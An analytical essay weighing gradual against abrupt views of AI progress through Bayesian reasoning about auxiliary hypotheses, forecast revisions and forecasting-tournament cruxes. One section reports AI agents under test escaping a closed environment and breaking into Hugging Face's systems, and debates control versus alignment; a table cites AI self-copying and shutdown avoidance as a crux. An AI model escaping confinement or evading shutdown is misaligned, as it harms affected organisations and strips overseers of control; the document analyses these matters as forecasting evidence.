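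Nordhaus derived six predictions about which way observable quantities should be moving. According to Hanson, the best estimates for four of the six went the opposite way. A forum reply, *Are we approaching the singularity*, grouped the six tests into two classes of evidence and accepted both as points against a singularity soon. Its writer still gave a near-term singularity a meaningful probability and doubted parts of the model, including its very high share of information capital.

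The tests distinguish well between Nordhaus's mechanism and steady growth, but less well between the gradual and abrupt views. His mechanism takes decades to become visible, whereas under the abrupt view little would show in national statistics until AI automates AI research, and then a great deal would show within a few years. If disappointing results on these tests before strong AGI had a 90% chance under the abrupt view and a 97% chance under the gradual view, seeing them would multiply the odds of the abrupt view relative to the gradual view by 0.93.

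Data since then have been mixed. US output per hour has grown somewhat faster since 2023 than in the 2010s, the direction Nordhaus's model predicts. But only 4.6% of firms were using AI in production at the start of 2024, and using that share in the productivity calculation gives a gain of 0.04%, so most of the pickup must have had other causes. The boom in data centres is adding to information capital, as the model requires. Employment has changed much less. The Census working paper found AI-related job cuts at only 2% of firms, though firms that used AI in more functions were more likely to report them.

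Of the later results, the elasticity of 0.25 that Demirer and colleagues found bears most directly on Nordhaus's question, because growth in his model accelerates only if the elasticity is above 1. Their estimate measures a slightly different quantity, how well AI's output at one stage of software production can replace human work at the next, and it comes from a single industry. But software is where AI has advanced furthest, and researchers can repeat the estimate for each new generation of tools.

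## Judging explanations offered after the fact

The low elasticity that Demirer and colleagues found counts against the abrupt view only if app publishing resembles research inside an AI company. People who hold the abrupt view can drop that assumption and keep the view. Similarly, when a model scores far higher than they expected, people who hold the gradual view reply that the test doesn't measure useful work. Such replies are sometimes right and sometimes evasive, so it helps to ask how plausible the blamed assumption was before the result came in.

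### Core beliefs and the belt around them

In 1906 the physicist Pierre Duhem pointed out that nobody can test a hypothesis in physics on its own. To derive a prediction, a physicist also has to assume that the instruments work, that nothing disturbs the experiment and that several other theories hold. These background assumptions are called auxiliary hypotheses. If the prediction fails, the hypothesis or at least one auxiliary hypothesis is false, but logic alone doesn't identify which. The philosopher W. V. Quine extended the point to all knowledge in 1951, and philosophers now call it the Duhem-Quine problem.

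The philosopher Imre Lakatos argued in 1970 that a research programme has a hard core of beliefs, which its members agree not to give up, and a protective belt of auxiliary hypotheses, which they change when predictions fail. He thought this reasonable as long as the changes lead to new predictions and some of those come true. He called a programme that meets this standard progressive, and one whose members only patch it after each failure degenerating.

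Astronomy has an example of each outcome. When Uranus strayed from its predicted path, astronomers kept Newton's theory and proposed that an unknown planet was pulling on Uranus. They found Neptune in 1846, close to where the calculations had put it. Astronomers also proposed an unknown planet, Vulcan, to explain why Mercury strayed from its path, but nobody ever found it. Einstein's theory of gravity eventually explained Mercury's orbit without an extra planet.

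The gradual view's central claim is that deployment limits AI's effects, and the abrupt view's is that AI speeds up AI research, which in turn improves AI. Neither claim implies a particular benchmark score for next year, so people can always argue about which assumptions to give up after a surprising score.

### How much blame the view deserves

In 1979 the philosopher Jon Dorling showed that when a prediction fails, Bayes's theorem can indicate how much to doubt the theory and how much to doubt the assumptions used with it. One of his cases was the Moon, whose motion speeds up slightly over the centuries. By the 1850s astronomers had found that Newton's theory explained only about half of this effect. Dorling assigned plausible probabilities to astronomers' beliefs at the time and found that the discrepancy should have barely reduced their confidence in Newton's theory, but greatly reduced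 their confidence that tides had no noticeable influence.

Colin Howson and Peter Urbach work through a similar example in their textbook *Scientific Reasoning*. The chemist William Prout had proposed that the atomic weight of every element is a whole multiple of hydrogen's, but chemists measured chlorine at 35.83. If someone starts out 90% confident in Prout's hypothesis and 60% confident that the measurements are accurate, the chlorine result lowers their confidence in the hypothesis only to 88%, but their confidence in the measurements to 7%.

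Here is the same calculation for AI, with invented numbers. Someone gives the gradual view 70% and the abrupt view 30%. The auxiliary hypothesis is that benchmarks measure the ability to do the job. A new model then gets a startlingly high score. The probability of such a score is 5% if the gradual view is right and benchmarks are valid, and 50% in every other case.

Suppose this person has only 30% confidence in benchmarks, whichever view is right. The probability of the score under the gradual view is then 0.3 × 0.05 + 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.365, against 0.5 under the abrupt view. The likelihood ratio is about 1.4, so belief in the gradual view falls from 70% to 63%. If confidence in benchmarks is 80% instead, the probability under the gradual view is 0.8 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.14, the ratio is about 3.6, and belief in the gradual view falls from 70% to 40%.

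| Belief in benchmarks before | Gradual view after one such score | Belief in benchmarks after one such score | Gradual view after many such scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 63% | 14% | 62% |
| 50% | 56% | 27% | 54% |
| 80% | 40% | 60% | 32% |
| 95% | 25% | 88% | 10% |

Two people who start with the same belief in the gradual view can therefore react very differently to the same news, and both reactions can be justified. They disagree about benchmarks, so they should argue about the evidence on benchmarks.

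Surprising scores can only rule out the combination of a gradual future and valid benchmarks, so after enough of them, further ones stop lowering confidence in the gradual view. As the last column shows, someone who started with 30% confidence that benchmarks are valid will never drop below 62% on the gradual view, however many records fall. But anyone who still favors that view after many such scores has, in effect, stopped believing that benchmarks measure useful ability, and can't later cite a disappointing benchmark as support.

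Michael Strevens, in *The Bayesian Treatment of Auxiliary Hypotheses* (2001), derived a general formula. If a result rules out the combination of a view and an auxiliary hypothesis, and matters in no other way, then:

belief in the view afterwards = h(1 − a) ÷ (1 − ha)

Here h is the prior credence in the view, and a is the credence in the auxiliary hypothesis given that the view is true. Setting h to 0.7 in the formula gives the last column of the table. The result therefore depends on how much people would trust benchmarks if the gradual view were right, and most of its defenders would trust them less than their opponents do.

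Branden Fitelson and Andrew Waterman objected in 2005 that the condition "matters in no other way" is much stronger than it looks. Take the person with 80% belief in benchmarks, and suppose the startling score had a probability of 90%, instead of 50%, if the abrupt view were true and the benchmarks valid. Belief in the gradual view would then fall to 28%. If that probability were only 10%, because nobody on the abrupt side expected such a leap either, belief in the gradual view would fall only to 64%. The size of the drop depends heavily on what the other side expected, which defenders leave out when they discuss only their own assumptions.

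Deborah Mayo raised a more basic objection in 1996. The calculation shows how to divide the blame among assumptions given one's beliefs, but it doesn't identify which assumption is false. Anyone can protect a favourite theory by claiming afterwards to have doubted the auxiliary assumption all along. The calculation is useful only if the beliefs were written down beforehand or there is separate evidence about the assumption.

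### What each side usually blames

Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* lays out the assumptions behind the gradual view. One is that the easier a task is to measure, the less it resembles professional work, so GPT-4's high score on the American bar exam, which rewards remembered knowledge, revealed little about whether it could practise law. Another is that a system may be able to do a task, but not dependably enough to be used for it. The last is that new technology takes time to spread. The abrupt view has its own assumptions, including one that few outsiders can check, that AI companies have better systems than they have released.

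| Side | Assumption | What it explains away | Separate evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradual | Benchmarks poorly reflect jobs | High scores | Success rates on real work |
| Gradual | Capability runs ahead of reliability | Impressive demonstrations | Repeated runs of the same task |
| Gradual | Diffusion takes a long time | Rapid product launches | How fast use rises once an obstacle goes |
| Abrupt | The dates have slipped | A milestone that hasn't arrived | Earlier forecasts of the same milestone |
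| Abrupt | Companies have stronger unreleased systems | Public models that stay on trend | Outside evaluators with inside access |
| Abrupt | Computing power is holding research back | Slow progress | Records of chips, power and spending |
| Abrupt | The test has reached its ceiling | Flat scores | Harder tests given to the same models |

Several of these assumptions are sometimes true. METR has trouble measuring time horizons above 16 hours, which is a real ceiling on measurement, and the slow rise in releases of finished software suggests a real lag. The assumptions are dangerous mainly because one is so often available to explain a result after the fact.

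### The launch of GPT-5

Many people expected a leap from GPT-5 in August 2025 and did not get one. Narayanan and Kapoor refused to treat either a disappointment or a breakthrough as evidence. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* points out that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had described the aim in some of his statements as usability rather than a leap in capability, but that the hype had obscured this. They considered GPT-5 a success because people got more out of it.

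Their refusal was consistent, but they found support elsewhere in the episode. They considered AI companies' turn to products and to helping customers highly consistent with their view, and mentioned OpenAI engineers who advise farmers on applying pesticide. A company that expected to automate its own research within a few years would also want customers, if only to pay for the computing power, so the likelihood ratio of that observation is probably close to 1.

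On the abrupt side, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, treated 2025 as evidence against his own view. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), he wrote that he had thought atypically fast progress that year was "pretty plausible" but had not seen it. He lowered his probability that AI would fully automate AI research before 2028, and concluded that full automation by then would probably require a trend-breaking breakthrough. He also saw a reasonable case for raising his probability of full automation by 2033, because METR's trend had held, but he thought the reasons for lowering it were stronger.

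Suppose the abrupt view gave unusually fast progress in 2025 a probability of 30%, and the gradual view gave it 5%. The likelihood ratio for not seeing that progress is 0.70 ÷ 0.95, or about 0.74, which would lower a 30% belief in the abrupt view to 24%. Greenblatt moved a date and kept his core view, but his confidence in the core view should have fallen by roughly this much too. The launch was therefore more than a reason to expect a delay, though it was only weak evidence against the abrupt view.

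### The frontier models of 2026

The models of 2026 put more pressure on the gradual view. In *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* (2026), Williams, who leans towards scepticism, lists their achievements, up to a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that a mathematician at Anthropic found with Claude and others have independently verified. He also recalls a 2022 tournament in which superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of winning the Olympiad gold that it won in July 2025. He concludes that the best sceptical arguments now concern only the speed and scale of the change, not its direction.

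Narayanan and Kapoor could always take that position, since they expected capabilities to keep rising. Anyone who forecast that deep learning was about to hit a wall can't adopt it without admitting the forecast was wrong.

In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, Naam's case for slower change rests on benchmark validity, and he supports it separately with data from OpenAI and Google on their own use of AI. He also argues that the self-improvement loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. He says that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI and that he could be making the same mistake.

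Greenblatt explains what went wrong that same year in more detail in Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* ("SWE" is software engineering). He reports that when results are easy to check, AI systems can manage software tasks about 20 times longer than they can on METR's tasks. He had expected a gap of about 4 times. On tasks picked at random inside AI companies, the length they can manage is 2 to 3 times shorter than on METR's. These results support the gradual side's view that benchmarks overstate AI's ability on ordinary work. They also support the abrupt side, because benchmarks understate AI's ability where results are easy to check, which includes much of the coding in AI research.

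Greenblatt and Naam disagree about whether the gap with real work is widening, but they measure slightly different gaps. Greenblatt compares real work with measured benchmark results and saw no rapid growth in the gap. Naam compares real work with extrapolated trends and finds it falling further behind the forecasts every month.

The abrupt side's case for a lasting acceleration rests here on unreleased models inside Anthropic. 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), a Chinese news report, says that Anthropic's index of test scores rose by about 29 points a year after October 2025, against about 15 before, and that METR's public report omits the evidence for ruling out computing power as the cause. Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron*, by a writer who works at OpenAI, reports that sceptics at OpenAI and Google DeepMind argued that these redactions left the result short of rigour, and that Anthropic's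 spending on computing was growing even faster than its models' abilities.

The two camps use data from different companies. Naam uses little or no data from Anthropic because, he says, it hasn't published any of the same quality, while METR's estimate of acceleration covers only Anthropic. Comparable records of real work from Anthropic would test both explanations.

Some evidence for the gradual side's assumptions comes from its opponents. The blogger who called METR's findings grim reviewed the newest model, GPT 6.2 Astra, in *AI #197*. He judged that it had the intelligence but had become less useful in many ways, and he kept using mostly an older model. His complaint about usefulness carries more weight because his own view doesn't depend on it.

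### The Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped a closed environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and tools. The Indian Express' *How ‘rogue’ AI agents became a ‘warning shot’ about humans losing control* reports that some researchers saw the breach as a failure of alignment, because the agents pursued goals their developers had not intended. Others considered it a failure of control and security, because OpenAI had not confined the agents properly.

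In 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor defended the claim that control without alignment is enough to limit the risks, writing that control "doesn't even seem particularly hard". The AI Futures Project argued against that claim the same year. The breach therefore tested a disagreement that both sides had stated beforehand, though the disagreement was more about safety than speed.

*The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss of control incidents*, published in September 2026, gave the gradual side's response. It conceded that the gradual view had paid too little attention to risks that arise while companies develop and evaluate models, and had been too confident that companies would take basic precautions. It also conceded that the view had underplayed how uneven AI's abilities are, and so had underestimated how quickly they could grow in areas such as cybersecurity. The paper still held that known methods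 of control would have prevented the breach, but it no longer described control as easy. It now calls for research into better methods and argues that control will keep pace only with enough investment.

A calculation of how much the breach should change each belief supports much of this. Say we start out 80% confident that companies take basic precautions and 70% confident in the gradual view. Under either view, a breach like this has a 5% probability if companies take precautions and a 50% probability if they don't. The breach then lowers confidence in the precautions to 29% and leaves confidence in the gradual view at 70%. Someone might argue that the abrupt view implies more capable agents, and so gives a breach a 10% probability even with precautions in place. Confidence in the gradual view would then fall to 64%.

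*Don't Let 'Misaligned' and 'Rogue' Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability* (Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues, 2026) blames the company's design choices and management, and warns that talk of rogue agents could give the company a legal defence. This fits the calculation, in which most of the shift in probability concerned the precautions, but it does not settle the argument about alignment. If agents escape again from an environment that does use the known controls, the gradual side's explanation will have failed.

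People who expect gradual change also claim one success. They had predicted continuity, meaning that dangerous behaviour would appear while the harm was still small, and these agents were easy to detect and far from causing serious damage. This is a fair point, but its weakness is that outsiders learn only of incidents that somebody detects.

### Following the AI 2027 dates

Delay is the most familiar explanation from people who expect an abrupt AI future. The dates are on record, but they are easy to misread because they refer to different milestones. The automated coder comes first, well before strong AGI. Between them is the superhuman AI researcher, the point where a company would rather rely on AI alone than on the best human researchers without AI.

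| Date of forecast | Milestone | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Strong AGI | 2028 | 2031 |
| November 2025 | Strong AGI | 2030 | 2035 |
| December 2025 | Automated coder | Late 2029 | – |
| April 2026 | Automated coder | Mid-2028 | – |
| August 2026 | Automated coder | November 2027 | January 2030 |
| August 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | About the end of 2028 | – |
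| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | 2027 | 2027 |

Kokotajlo's November 2025 forecast of 2030 was for strong AGI, while his August 2026 forecast of November 2027 was for the automated coder, so the three-year gap between them is not a change in his view. He moved strong AGI two years later during 2025, then moved the automated coder about two years earlier between December 2025 and August 2026. The superhuman researcher moved forward by perhaps a year in under three months.

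In their recent forecasts, the closest equivalent to strong AGI is AI that can do all white-collar work. In November, Lifland and colleagues gave it a 35% to 65% chance of arriving before 2028. For Kokotajlo, that is close to his original forecast.

In *Introducing AI 2027*, the launch post on Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander wrote that Kokotajlo's median had moved from 2027 to 2028 while the group was writing the scenario, and that they kept 2027 partly because it would have been "annoying to change". He suggested treating the scenario as faster than about 80% of the possibilities. A defender who now says that the authors expected a later date is therefore repeating what was published at launch.

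When AI Futures Project replaced its model in December 2025, *AI Futures Model* (2025) put the median for full coding automation about three to five years later than the previous model had, and attributed this mainly to better modelling of how AI automates research. The Japanese editor 一色 (2026), in *AGIは2031年、ASIは2034年に来る？*, reported the new central dates as May 2031 for the automated coder and July 2034 for superintelligence, but explained the delay by shortages of electricity, data centres and chips. Readers who accepted his explanation would have thought the forecasters had learned something new about the world, when they had mostly corrected their model.

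The next revision, AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), came out in April, subtitled "We told you we'd be updating in both directions!" The boast is reasonable, because these forecasts have not stayed a fixed number of years away, as doomsday forecasts are notorious for doing. Kokotajlo's median for strong AGI was about three years away in April 2025 and between four and five years away that November. By November 2026, he thought the superhuman researcher would probably arrive within 14 months.

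The November jump followed METR's report about Anthropic, which gave a result that Lifland and colleagues' own model had rated very unlikely. They looked into why the model had failed and called their analysis highly preliminary. The error was in the direction of their own view, but they still need to explain it, because the dates the model now produces are less credible after it gave so little chance to what happened.

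### Four tests for a rescue

The easiest thing to check is whether somebody stated the assumption beforehand. Narayanan and Kapoor published their doubts about benchmarks in April 2025, before any of the three episodes, and Kokotajlo's later median was public at launch. The unevenness of AI's abilities does worse on this test, because the gradual side used it to explain a surprise after admitting to having underplayed it. The explanation may still be true, but it should get little credit until someone has used it to make a successful prediction.

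It also matters whether anyone can check the assumption without relying on the result it is meant to explain away. Researchers can use logs of real work to check whether a benchmark is valid. Claims about unseen internal systems were almost impossible to check until METR gained access to Anthropic, and because of redactions, outsiders still have to take part of the answer on trust. When only an assumption's defenders can verify it, other people should give it less weight than its defenders do.

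Lakatos's test was whether the new assumption predicts anything else, and Greenblatt's explanation does well on it. If AI can complete long tasks because the results are easy to check, it should also do unusually well at mathematics that a computer can verify, and poorly at open-ended work. The 2026 proofs fit this, and so does METR's November finding that the same systems did much worse on open-ended tasks. The gradual side gives a similar explanation for the rapid gains in cyberattacks, a field it considers unusual because agents can act without people. If that explanation is right, fields where agents need people should not show the same surge.

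The most revealing test of an explanation is whether it would also have explained the opposite result. Under probability theory, if a startling score would lower belief in the gradual view, its absence must raise it. A year without such a score should raise belief in the gradual view from 70% to 80% for the person with 80% belief in benchmarks, and to 75% for the person with 30%. Someone who would blame the benchmark for a high score but count a low score as support for the gradual view is treating the same benchmark as both unreliable and reliable. Someone who blames slow progress on a lack of computing power should expect a burst of progress when the chips arrive, and say how large.

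### Can either view fail?

Critics charge both sides with holding views that no evidence could overturn. Narayanan and Kapoor come close to admitting this of their own view. They regard their thesis as a very weak claim about how technology affects society, and say many readers will find it "almost tautological". Their essay, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, also offers the view as a description of present AI, a prediction, and a prescription for how to treat it. Events can't refute a prescription, so if AI companies gave their systems free rein and the world changed within a few years, a defender could reply that people had chosen badly.

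Narayanan and Kapoor decline to write scenarios for 2035 or 2045 because they think such forecasting makes sense only within the other worldview. They say they are specific where they can be. Besides their prediction about forecasting elections, they predicted that AI will not meaningfully beat trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests. They are also turning their Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which tests AI agents, into an early warning system for important thresholds. They expect that crossing those thresholds would make their claims about barriers much harder to defend. They accept that if they are wrong, they will probably be completely wrong.

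In September 2026 the gradual side wrote that another test of its framework's usefulness would be whether public anger over the breach leads to real changes at AI companies. The joint statement's promise to give up the view if companies deploy strong AGI within the decade is weaker than it looks, because Narayanan and Kapoor have also argued that people may not be able to tell whether someone has built AGI, even afterwards. They would need to say in advance what would convince them.

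Critics of the abrupt view say its proponents can always move a predicted date or claim that a hidden model exists. In Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, Greenblatt shows how to make such a claim more precise. He gives Anthropic some credit for making a prediction, but wishes it had defined its terms more precisely and forecast the steps along the way. He then restates the prediction so that it can be proved false, describes what would have to happen in the period up to 2027, and argues that the prediction is unlikely to come true.

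The AI Futures Project can reply that it publishes full probability distributions, which evidence can count against, though some more than others. In August 2026 Kokotajlo gave a 90% chance that the automated coder would arrive by April 2030, while Lifland's 90% range stretched to 2070. If no automated coder exists in April 2030, as the gradual view would have led people to expect, a 30% belief in the abrupt view should drop to about 4% on Kokotajlo's distribution but only to about 18% on Lifland's.

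Both forecasts assume that AI companies go as fast as technically feasible, with no substantial deliberate slowdown. This condition is sensible, and the forecasters stated it beforehand, but people could use it to excuse a wrong forecast. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI have all called for slowing the development of the most powerful systems, so somebody will probably invoke the condition. If the forecasters don't say before then how many months a given pause should add, people could blame any missed date on the pause.

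## Choosing observations that separate the views

The best protection against excuses of this kind is to choose the evidence before it arrives, by finding questions to which the gradual and abrupt views imply clearly different answers. On most of the questions people argue about, the two views don't clearly differ.

### A procedure for picking questions

Researchers can compare the two views using questions that have a deadline and a rule for settling them. Each side gives its probability of a yes before anyone knows the answer. The researchers then calculate the expected information, which is the average weight of evidence the answer will supply, and drop any question to which both sides give about the same probability.

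As scored earlier, an observation with a 60% chance under the abrupt view and a 50% chance under the gradual view gives about 0.03 bits of evidence on average if the abrupt view is true. One with chances of 30% and 3% gives about 0.67 bits, more than twenty times as much, even though it probably won't happen under either view. The odds on the abrupt view rise tenfold if it happens and fall by a bit more than a quarter if it doesn't (0.70 ÷ 0.97 = 0.72).

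A question is less useful when the people who settle it make mistakes. Suppose the judges get the 30/3 question wrong one time in ten, in either direction. They will then announce a yes with probability 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.34 under the abrupt view and 0.03 × 0.9 + 0.97 × 0.1 = 0.124 under the gradual view. The expected information falls from 0.67 bits to 0.23. A less interesting question with a clear answer can therefore be more useful than an interesting one whose answer is disputed.

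The probabilities in the formula should describe how likely the observation would be if a view were true, which is not always what people who hold the view forecast. The most thorough search for such questions so far shows how much the two can differ.

### Two months of looking for better questions

*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger et al., 2024) describes a project that the Forecasting Research Institute, a non-profit that studies how people make predictions, ran in April and May 2023. The project brought together 22 people who disagreed about whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe (human extinction or an unrecoverable collapse of civilisation) by 2100. The 11 sceptics were nine superforecasters and two specialists. The 11 concerned participants were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the field.

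This disagreement was about danger, while the gradual and abrupt views are about speed, but the two questions overlap a good deal. The sceptics tended to assume that the world usually changes slowly. The concerned group's median forecast for when AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450. Yet both groups thought it very likely that AI would surpass people at more than 95% of economically relevant mental work by 2100 (88% and 90%).

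Participants read background material, debated on a private forum and met a member of the other group for a video call every two weeks. On the calls, each had to summarise the other's position and help look for a "crux", a question that would be resolved by 2030 and whose answer would shift their estimates of the likelihood of catastrophe. They and the researchers came up with about 250 ideas. The researchers turned 33 of these into questions for ten-minute forecasts and gave four a fuller treatment of about an hour each.

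For each question, participants estimated the probability of a yes and the probability of catastrophe given a yes. From these, the researchers calculated the probability of catastrophe given a no. They then measured how far the answer would move a person's own estimate on average, and compared that with being told for certain whether the catastrophe happens. In their example, Alice puts the risk of catastrophe at 20%. She thinks there is a 35% chance that by 2030 AI will be able to copy itself and avoid shutdown. A yes would raise her risk estimate to 28%, and a no would lower it to 15.7%. The question provides 0.015 bits of information, only 2% of what she would get from perfect knowledge, which is about as useful as the concerned group's better questions.

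The table gives the median answers to some of the questions. Each figure is a separate median, so the numbers in a row come from different people and don't average out exactly.

| Question, to settle by 2030 | Probability of yes, concerned | Probability of yes, sceptics | Risk estimate if yes / if no, concerned | Risk estimate if yes / if no, sceptics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR or a similar group finds that AI can copy itself and avoid shutdown | 25% | 1% | 25% / 23% | 1% / 0.1% |
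| Respected alignment researchers change their minds about the risk | 20% | 3% | 6% / 32% | 0.1% / 0.1% |
| Superforecasters change their minds about the risk | 30% | 5% | 28% / 17% | 1% / 0.02% |
| The government requires tests before a company releases a model | 80% | 10% | 21% / 21% | 0.1% / 0.1% |
| US economic growth averages more than 4% a year from 2023 to 2030 | 25% | 10% | 25% / 25% | 0.1% / 0.1% |

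The question about METR was among the best at narrowing the disagreement between the two sides. Rosenberg and colleagues calculated that knowing the answer would, on average, reduce the gap between a typical pair of opponents from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5, or by 5%. A yes would raise the median sceptic's estimate tenfold, while a no would reassure the concerned side a little, since years would have passed without a danger they thought plausible.

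The question about compulsory testing separated the two views poorly, even though the groups' forecasts were 80% and 10%. Those numbers would provide about two bits of evidence if they represented the two views. But the median participant in each group would not have changed their estimate of catastrophe whatever the answer, because the gap in forecasts came from different expectations about politics. The procedure therefore needs another step, asking each side what it would conclude from a yes and from a no. If both would conclude nothing, the question tests their political judgment and should be dropped.

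The growth question had no value for the median member of either group, even though people often cite growth as the thing to watch. Questions about other people changing their minds did well, presumably because a trusted colleague's change of mind would mean that something important had come to light. But these questions leave other people to work out which evidence matters.

By the end, the sceptics' median estimate had moved from 0.10% to 0.12% and the concerned group's from 25% to 20%. Three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates credited the response of governments and the public to AI that spring. Misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the stalemate, since each group could summarise the other's arguments well. The median sceptic had spent 80 hours and the median concerned participant 31.

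Near-term evidence rarely separates the two views partly because a person's belief today has to equal the average of what they expect to believe later. Someone at 0.1% therefore can't give more than a 10% chance to ending up at 1%, because 10% of 1% is already 0.1%. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* also argues that if a single question could greatly reduce a large disagreement, the people involved would probably disagree less already. I. J. Good's "weight of evidence" has no such limit for an outsider who is undecided between two views, so the same questions can be more useful to that outsider than to the participants.

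People also pictured different things from the same question. When asked whether an AI would resist shutdown, someone who expects danger may imagine a system defying a government, while a sceptic may imagine a case that meets the wording only on a technicality. They would probably have disagreed in the same way about the Hugging Face breach of 2026, since escaping a closed environment is not the same as copying oneself and surviving attempts at shutdown.

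### What the institute's later panels found

Many of the institute's near-term questions are now settled or nearly so, and both kinds of forecaster were too cautious. In its 2022 tournament, which led to the 2023 project, superforecasters expected an AI to win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035 and experts expected it in 2030, but it happened in 2025. According to a secondary source, the You On AI Field Guide's *Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, a September 2025 follow-up found that superforecasters had assigned only a 9.7% probability to benchmark results that had since occurred.

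The institute has since set up a standing panel of experts. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) reports median AGI dates of 2050 for the experts and 2047 for superforecasters, both assuming that AGI arrives this century. The institute used a demanding definition of AGI and said that recent benchmark results suggest the median expert is substantially underestimating progress. So AGI dates hardly separate these two groups, just as forecasts of powerful AI by 2100 hardly separated the sceptics from the concerned in 2023.

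The more worried forecasters predicted the Olympiad result more accurately, though both groups were wrong. The institute leaves open how much accurate forecasts for 2030 should increase trust in a forecast for 2100. The same doubt applies to the gradual and abrupt views, because skill at forecasting benchmarks may not carry over to long-term forecasts.

### Five candidates

Narayanan and Kapoor wrote in their Knight First Amendment Institute essay that they had not tried to put probabilities on their predictions. The AI Futures Project has published probabilities for milestones, but not for most of the questions below. The numbers in the next table are therefore rough judgments, as of late November 2026, of what each view implies for the end of 2027. The last two columns show the expected information if the abrupt view is true, first with perfect judges and then with judges who are wrong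 at the stated rate.

| By the end of 2027 | Abrupt | Gradual | Judges wrong | Bits, perfect judges | Bits, real judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI clearly beats teams of trained people at geopolitical forecasting | 60% | 45% | 10% | 0.07 | 0.04 |
| A general assistant works reliably without customisation | 25% | 5% | 10% | 0.32 | 0.12 |
| Research at a leading company runs at three times its earlier pace, after allowing for computing power and staff | 40% | 5% | 20% | 0.80 | 0.15 |
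| Agents do open-ended research that experts accept as readily as human work | 40% | 10% | 10% | 0.45 | 0.22 |
| High-stakes professions adopt AI quickly without redesigning their work | 20% | 10% | 20% | 0.06 | 0.01 |

The judges' error rate matters almost as much as the gap between the views. If outside evaluators could halve their error rate on the research-pace question, that question would provide 0.34 bits and become the best in the table.

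### Forecasting elections

Narayanan and Kapoor chose forecasting and persuasion as test cases because they think people already perform near the limit of what is possible in both. Much of what decides an election, for example, is chance, so even a perfect forecaster would often be wrong. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a 2026 critique, quotes their prediction that AI would not "meaningfully outperform trained humans", particularly teams, and especially teams with simple automated tools, at forecasting geopolitical events.

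The evidence has changed quickly. In February 2026 the forecasting platform Metaculus (2026) said that its professional forecasters still led AI systems and projected that AI would pass them by mid-2027. In July the Forecasting Research Institute reported that the best AI systems had probably matched superforecasters on its own test, ForecastBench. On 5 September an AI won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time. Other AI systems came second and fifth, according to the Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*.

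None of this quite contradicts the prediction as written, because AI has only drawn level, and the Cup doesn't pit it against organised teams of trained people. The Cup's questions also range well beyond geopolitics. Delo's *Umetna inteligenca zdaj prekaša najboljše človeške napovedovalce*, a report in Slovene, gives examples including a hantavirus outbreak and the price of Brent crude. In Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), a forecaster who works with one of the AI companies compares the recent tournaments to exhibition matches. His caution is more credible because he would gain from saying the opposite. The betting profits that AI developers report are even harder to use as evidence. One developer turned $35 into $1.94 million on a prediction market in seven months, but his firm's system missed the top five in the Cup, and the news doesn't cover people who lost similar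 bets.

Parity would also follow from Narayanan and Kapoor's reasoning. If people are already near the limit, AI should catch up with them and then stall. A more informative test is whether AI keeps improving at the same rate now that it has caught up. Barbara Mellers and colleagues found, according to the Hindustan Times report, that superforecasters could predict events 300 days ahead as reliably as ordinary forecasters could 60 days ahead. That gap is a useful yardstick for a "meaningful" lead. An AI that opened a similar lead over teams of superforecasters, on questions restricted to geopolitics, would have beaten them by any reasonable reading.

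Such a test would need a rule about which tools the human teams may use. Top forecasters already use AI to find information, but the prediction allows them only simple automated help. If the human teams may consult a chatbot, the test would compare two mixtures of human and AI work.

Even a clear AI victory would be stronger evidence about Narayanan and Kapoor's judgment than about the speed of change. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* says the core of their thesis is the causal framework, not any specific impact. Someone can accept slow deployment and still expect AI to be excellent at forecasting. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* says that people who extrapolate trends had long expected AI to beat the best forecasters in 2026 or 2027, without needing research to accelerate. The table therefore uses 45% as the probability of an AI victory under the gradual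 view. At 15%, which might be closer to Narayanan and Kapoor's original confidence, the question would be worth 0.77 bits with perfect judges instead of 0.07.

AI forecasters can't yet take over choosing the questions either. The procedure depends on conditional forecasts, which give the probability of one thing if another is true. The Forecasting Research Institute tested AI about a year ago and found it significantly worse at conditional questions than at ordinary ones. In Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (November 2026), people at the institute still rate AI below top superforecasters on conditional questions.

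### Persuading people against their own interest

Narayanan and Kapoor made the same prediction about persuading people to act against their own self-interest. The strongest test of anything close to this is in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), which reports four experiments in which 6,923 people held text conversations with either an AI or a human persuader.

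In the first three experiments, people rated a policy position from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who chose the topics and were paid to prepare. The debaters moved opinions 8.3 points more than a neutral chat did, and AI moved them 4.6 points more than the debaters did. Coaching the debaters with the same AI did not close the gap. In the fourth experiment, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Professional fundraisers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years increased the average gift by about 7 pence, and AI increased it by about 21 pence.

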